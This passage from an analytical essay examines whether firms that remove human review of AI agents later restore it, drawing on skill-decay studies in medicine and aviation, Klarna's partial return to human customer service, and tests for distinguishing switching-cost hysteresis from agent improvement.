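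Refunds clerks are in one of the more exposed groups. Executives who discussed office and administrative work, a category that includes customer service representatives, mentioned AI replacing it about twice as often as improving it. For software developers, they mentioned replacement about six times for every ten mentions of improvement. Executives also expected routine clerical work to shrink by more than 2 percentage points as a share of their workforce by 2028. If those expectations are right, many large firms will lose employees they might have recruited as reviewers, even if those employees weren't reviewing AI systems at the time.

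Cheap, rented technology would not by itself make firms quick to restore human review, because they would still have to pay to bring their reviewers back. That decision depends most on the state of the reviewers, and the best evidence on this comes from hospitals and cockpits.

### Whether people lose the ability to check

The models of skill decay assume that people who stop checking get worse at it. Gan and Gan regard a study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) as the closest observation of this. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Several centres introduced an AI system that points out possible adenomas, but doctors still did some procedures without it. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before the system was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of those examined without it afterwards.

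That is a drop of about a fifth. The detection rate is a share of all patients, including those without an adenoma, so it understates how often doctors find an adenoma when there is one. If 40 percent of patients had an adenoma, doctors went from finding it in 71 percent of those patients to 56 percent.

The study was observational, meaning nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI. Gan and Gan note that doctors' effort or the mix of patients may have changed, as well as doctors' skill. In the example above, the rate would also have dropped to 22.4 percent if the doctors were as skilled as before but only 31.5 percent of the later patients had an adenoma. This could happen if doctors began reserving the AI system for patients they thought were more likely to have one.

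Even if the whole decline was a loss of skill, it is an imperfect guide to how much skill a retailer's former clerks would lose. The doctors were still performing colonoscopies, often with the system's help. Clerks who have moved to other work get no practice and might lose more. But judging a refund is a simpler skill and may be easier to recover. This before-and-after comparison also doesn't show how long it takes to regain the lost skill, which a firm needs to know to estimate its restoration cost.

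Suppose the retailer's returning reviewers caught a fifth fewer errors than they used to, in line with the colonoscopy figures. They would prevent about $79,000 of losses a year instead of $100,000. If each switch costs $100,000, the retailer should wait to restore review until the saving from running without it falls to $44,000, instead of $59,000. Customers and the firm would be exposed to just as many of the agent's errors, but the rehired reviewers would catch fewer of them.

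Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran an experiment in which people learned to use a programming library, a package of ready-made code. According to Gan and Gan, it showed that AI assistance can affect how much people learn, and that the effect depends on how they use it. Because it was an experiment, it provides better evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study. But it studied people acquiring a new skill, so it does not measure whether experienced engineers forget how to review code, or how quickly.

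It is mainly relevant to the supply of new reviewers. A software company that wants to restore approvals needs engineers who can find faults the coding agent missed. If junior engineers learned the product by asking the same agent to explain it, the company may have few competent reviewers even if it has plenty of staff. The effect would also depend on how the juniors used the agent, so a company could reduce the problem without banning the agent.

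Aviation has a longer record. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) studied 126 randomly chosen airline pilots and found that recent practice was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well they flew an approach by hand. Other simulator tests found that pilots who rely on automation retain the skill of controlling the aircraft better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. By analogy, a clerk who returned after two years would still know how to use the approval screen but might no longer recognize implausible complaints. These studies are also observational, and none follows the same people from regular practice through a period without it and back again.

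Regulators have turned such findings into rules. A US nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in the job every quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. For a refunds clerk on $50,000 a year, 40 hours is worth about $1,000 in wages, far less than the three to six months' pay assumed earlier for hiring and training a new clerk. This suggests that refreshing the skills of people who are still employed and qualified is much cheaper than replacing people who have left. Reactor operators also take regular tests and practise for emergencies, so the low cost of bringing them back depends on continuous spending to maintain their skills.

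A rule of this kind works only if someone records how often it is followed. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was not in a good position to determine how often pilots did so. Similarly, a firm that says it could bring its reviewers back at short notice should be able to state when they last did a review.

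### The partial return of people at Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, has been more public than most firms about its second thoughts on automation. In February 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that AI could already do all the jobs that people do. Fortune (2025) reported that in May he said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organising customer service, and that this had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people so that customers could always reach a person.

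Klarna's shift back toward human customer service was smaller than it sounds. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Klarna was testing a group of remote workers, who Siemiatkowski hoped would eventually replace a few thousand outsourced agents. Klarna had therefore been using thousands of people in customer service all along. A company spokesperson told Fortune that, apart from hiring these freelancers, Klarna was still not replacing employees who left. Mousico's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* quotes the company describing the pilot as "not a step back from automation".

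Klarna's case is evidence that a firm can regret replacing people with AI and partly reverse course, but Klarna recruited people to talk to customers. In human review, a person checks what the AI system is about to do and can stop it. An employee who talks to a customer may correct the system's wrong answer only after the customer has received it. The case shows a return of human review only if the employees also approved the system's actions.

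Some details of the Klarna case do bear on the theory. A firm unsure how many people it will need would be expected to use freelancers who log in as needed, though Klarna may simply have thought they would do better work than its outsourced agents. Not replacing people who leave reduces staff without severance pay, and a retailer could gradually lose its reviewers this way without deciding to. The executive who announced the partial reversal was the one who had promoted AI most strongly. Based on research on escalation, one would expect him to have been more reluctant, although a single executive proves little.

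To apply Dixit's model to a firm, an observer needs to know when the firm removed human review and how much it was saving at the time. The observer also needs to know when managers first learned of a problem, when reviewers could again stop the system, and how much the firm spent in between. The time between those last two dates is especially easy to misread. If a firm restored review nine months after its first serious error, it may have waited three months for the problem to pass and spent the other six recruiting, in which case only the first three months would show a reluctance to switch.

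It can also be unclear when human review has been restored. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, studied how scientists supervise AI agents, partly through fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They argue that putting a person back into the process is not enough unless that person knows what the system can and cannot do, can see what it has done, has control over it, and can step in before the damage is complete. For example, an employee who can stop an agent but cannot see its work does not know when to stop it. The study explains how oversight fails but does not measure how often.

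They also distinguish checking an agent's work afterwards from monitoring it as it happens and from setting its limits in advance. A retailer that responded to bad refunds by auditing last month's payments would have better information, but it would not have restored human review, because the money would already be gone. If it had ten new clerks each approve 2,000 refunds a day on a screen, they would have about 14 seconds per refund in an eight-hour day, which is too little time for real review.

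Headcounts can also mislead by hiding a shortage of senior people, as Gan and Gan illustrate with ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Submissions rose by about 60 percent between 2024 and 2025. The conference more than doubled its list of reviewers, helped by a new rule on who had to review. But the number of senior researchers who weigh the reviews and help make decisions rose by only 32 percent, so each had more papers to handle. Similarly, a retailer might rehire its clerks within months but still lack the two or three people who used to settle difficult cases.

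### How to recognise hysteresis

A firm that still runs without reviewers shows hysteresis only if the saving from doing so has returned to a level at which the firm used to keep human review. The wages and time saved must have returned to their earlier levels, and so must the losses from errors.

The next table applies the test to two retailers that are identical except that one has removed human review. Removing review and restoring it each cost $100,000, and the interest rate and volatility are the same as before. Each row shows what a retailer that follows the theory should do.

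| Yearly saving | Yearly error losses | Retailer that still has reviewers | Retailer without reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $180,000 | $100,000 | Removes review | Stays without |
| $130,000 | $100,000 | Keeps review | Stays without |
| $130,000 | $60,000 | Removes review | Stays without |
| $50,000 | $100,000 | Keeps review | Restores review |

Only the second row shows hysteresis, since the two retailers there end up with different arrangements solely because of their pasts. In the third row, a better agent has cut error losses by $40,000 a year. This lowers the removal trigger to about $120,000, so even a retailer that had never removed review would now do so. An observer who saw only the saving would confuse the second row with the third.

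This confusion is likely to be common, since AI systems have improved quickly. A firm might remove review in 2025, suffer heavy losses, wait, and find in 2026 that a new version of the agent had solved the problem. Waiting would look justified, but the firm would not have brought its reviewers back whether doing so was cheap or expensive. To separate the two explanations, the retailer could test each new version of the agent on a fixed set of old refund cases, with answers that experienced clerks had agreed on. If the error rate had not improved and the saving had returned to its old level, improvements in the agent could not explain why the reviewers had not returned. The cases would have to stay out of the agent's training data, and the retailer would need to add new ones as customers found new ways to cheat.

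Another approach is to compare older firms with new ones, which have no existing system to replace. Suppose that retailers founded this year choose to have people approve refunds, while older retailers of the same size, selling the same goods and using the same agent, do not. Switching costs would be a natural explanation. New firms are only a rough benchmark, because they must pay to set up either arrangement and may be more cautious while they build a reputation.

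News reports are a poor substitute for either test because reporters are more likely to cover a well-known company that brings people back, especially if its chief executive had promised the opposite, than one that quietly goes on losing money. Suppose 500 firms regret removing human review, and 200 restore it while 300 don't. If newspapers report a quarter of the restorations but only one in a hundred of the failures to restore, readers will learn of 50 firms that restored review and three that didn't. They would conclude that 94 percent of disappointed firms restore review, when the true figure is 40 percent.

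Reported cases will also make restoration look quicker than it is. A firm that removed review in January 2025 can have gone without it for at most 23 months by December 2026. If the firm takes four years to restore review, it cannot appear in a list of reported restorations until 2029. The bias can also run the other way, since a firm that restores review within weeks may never have announced the removal. To avoid both problems, a researcher would have to enrol firms when they removed review and follow all of them, including those that had nothing to announce.
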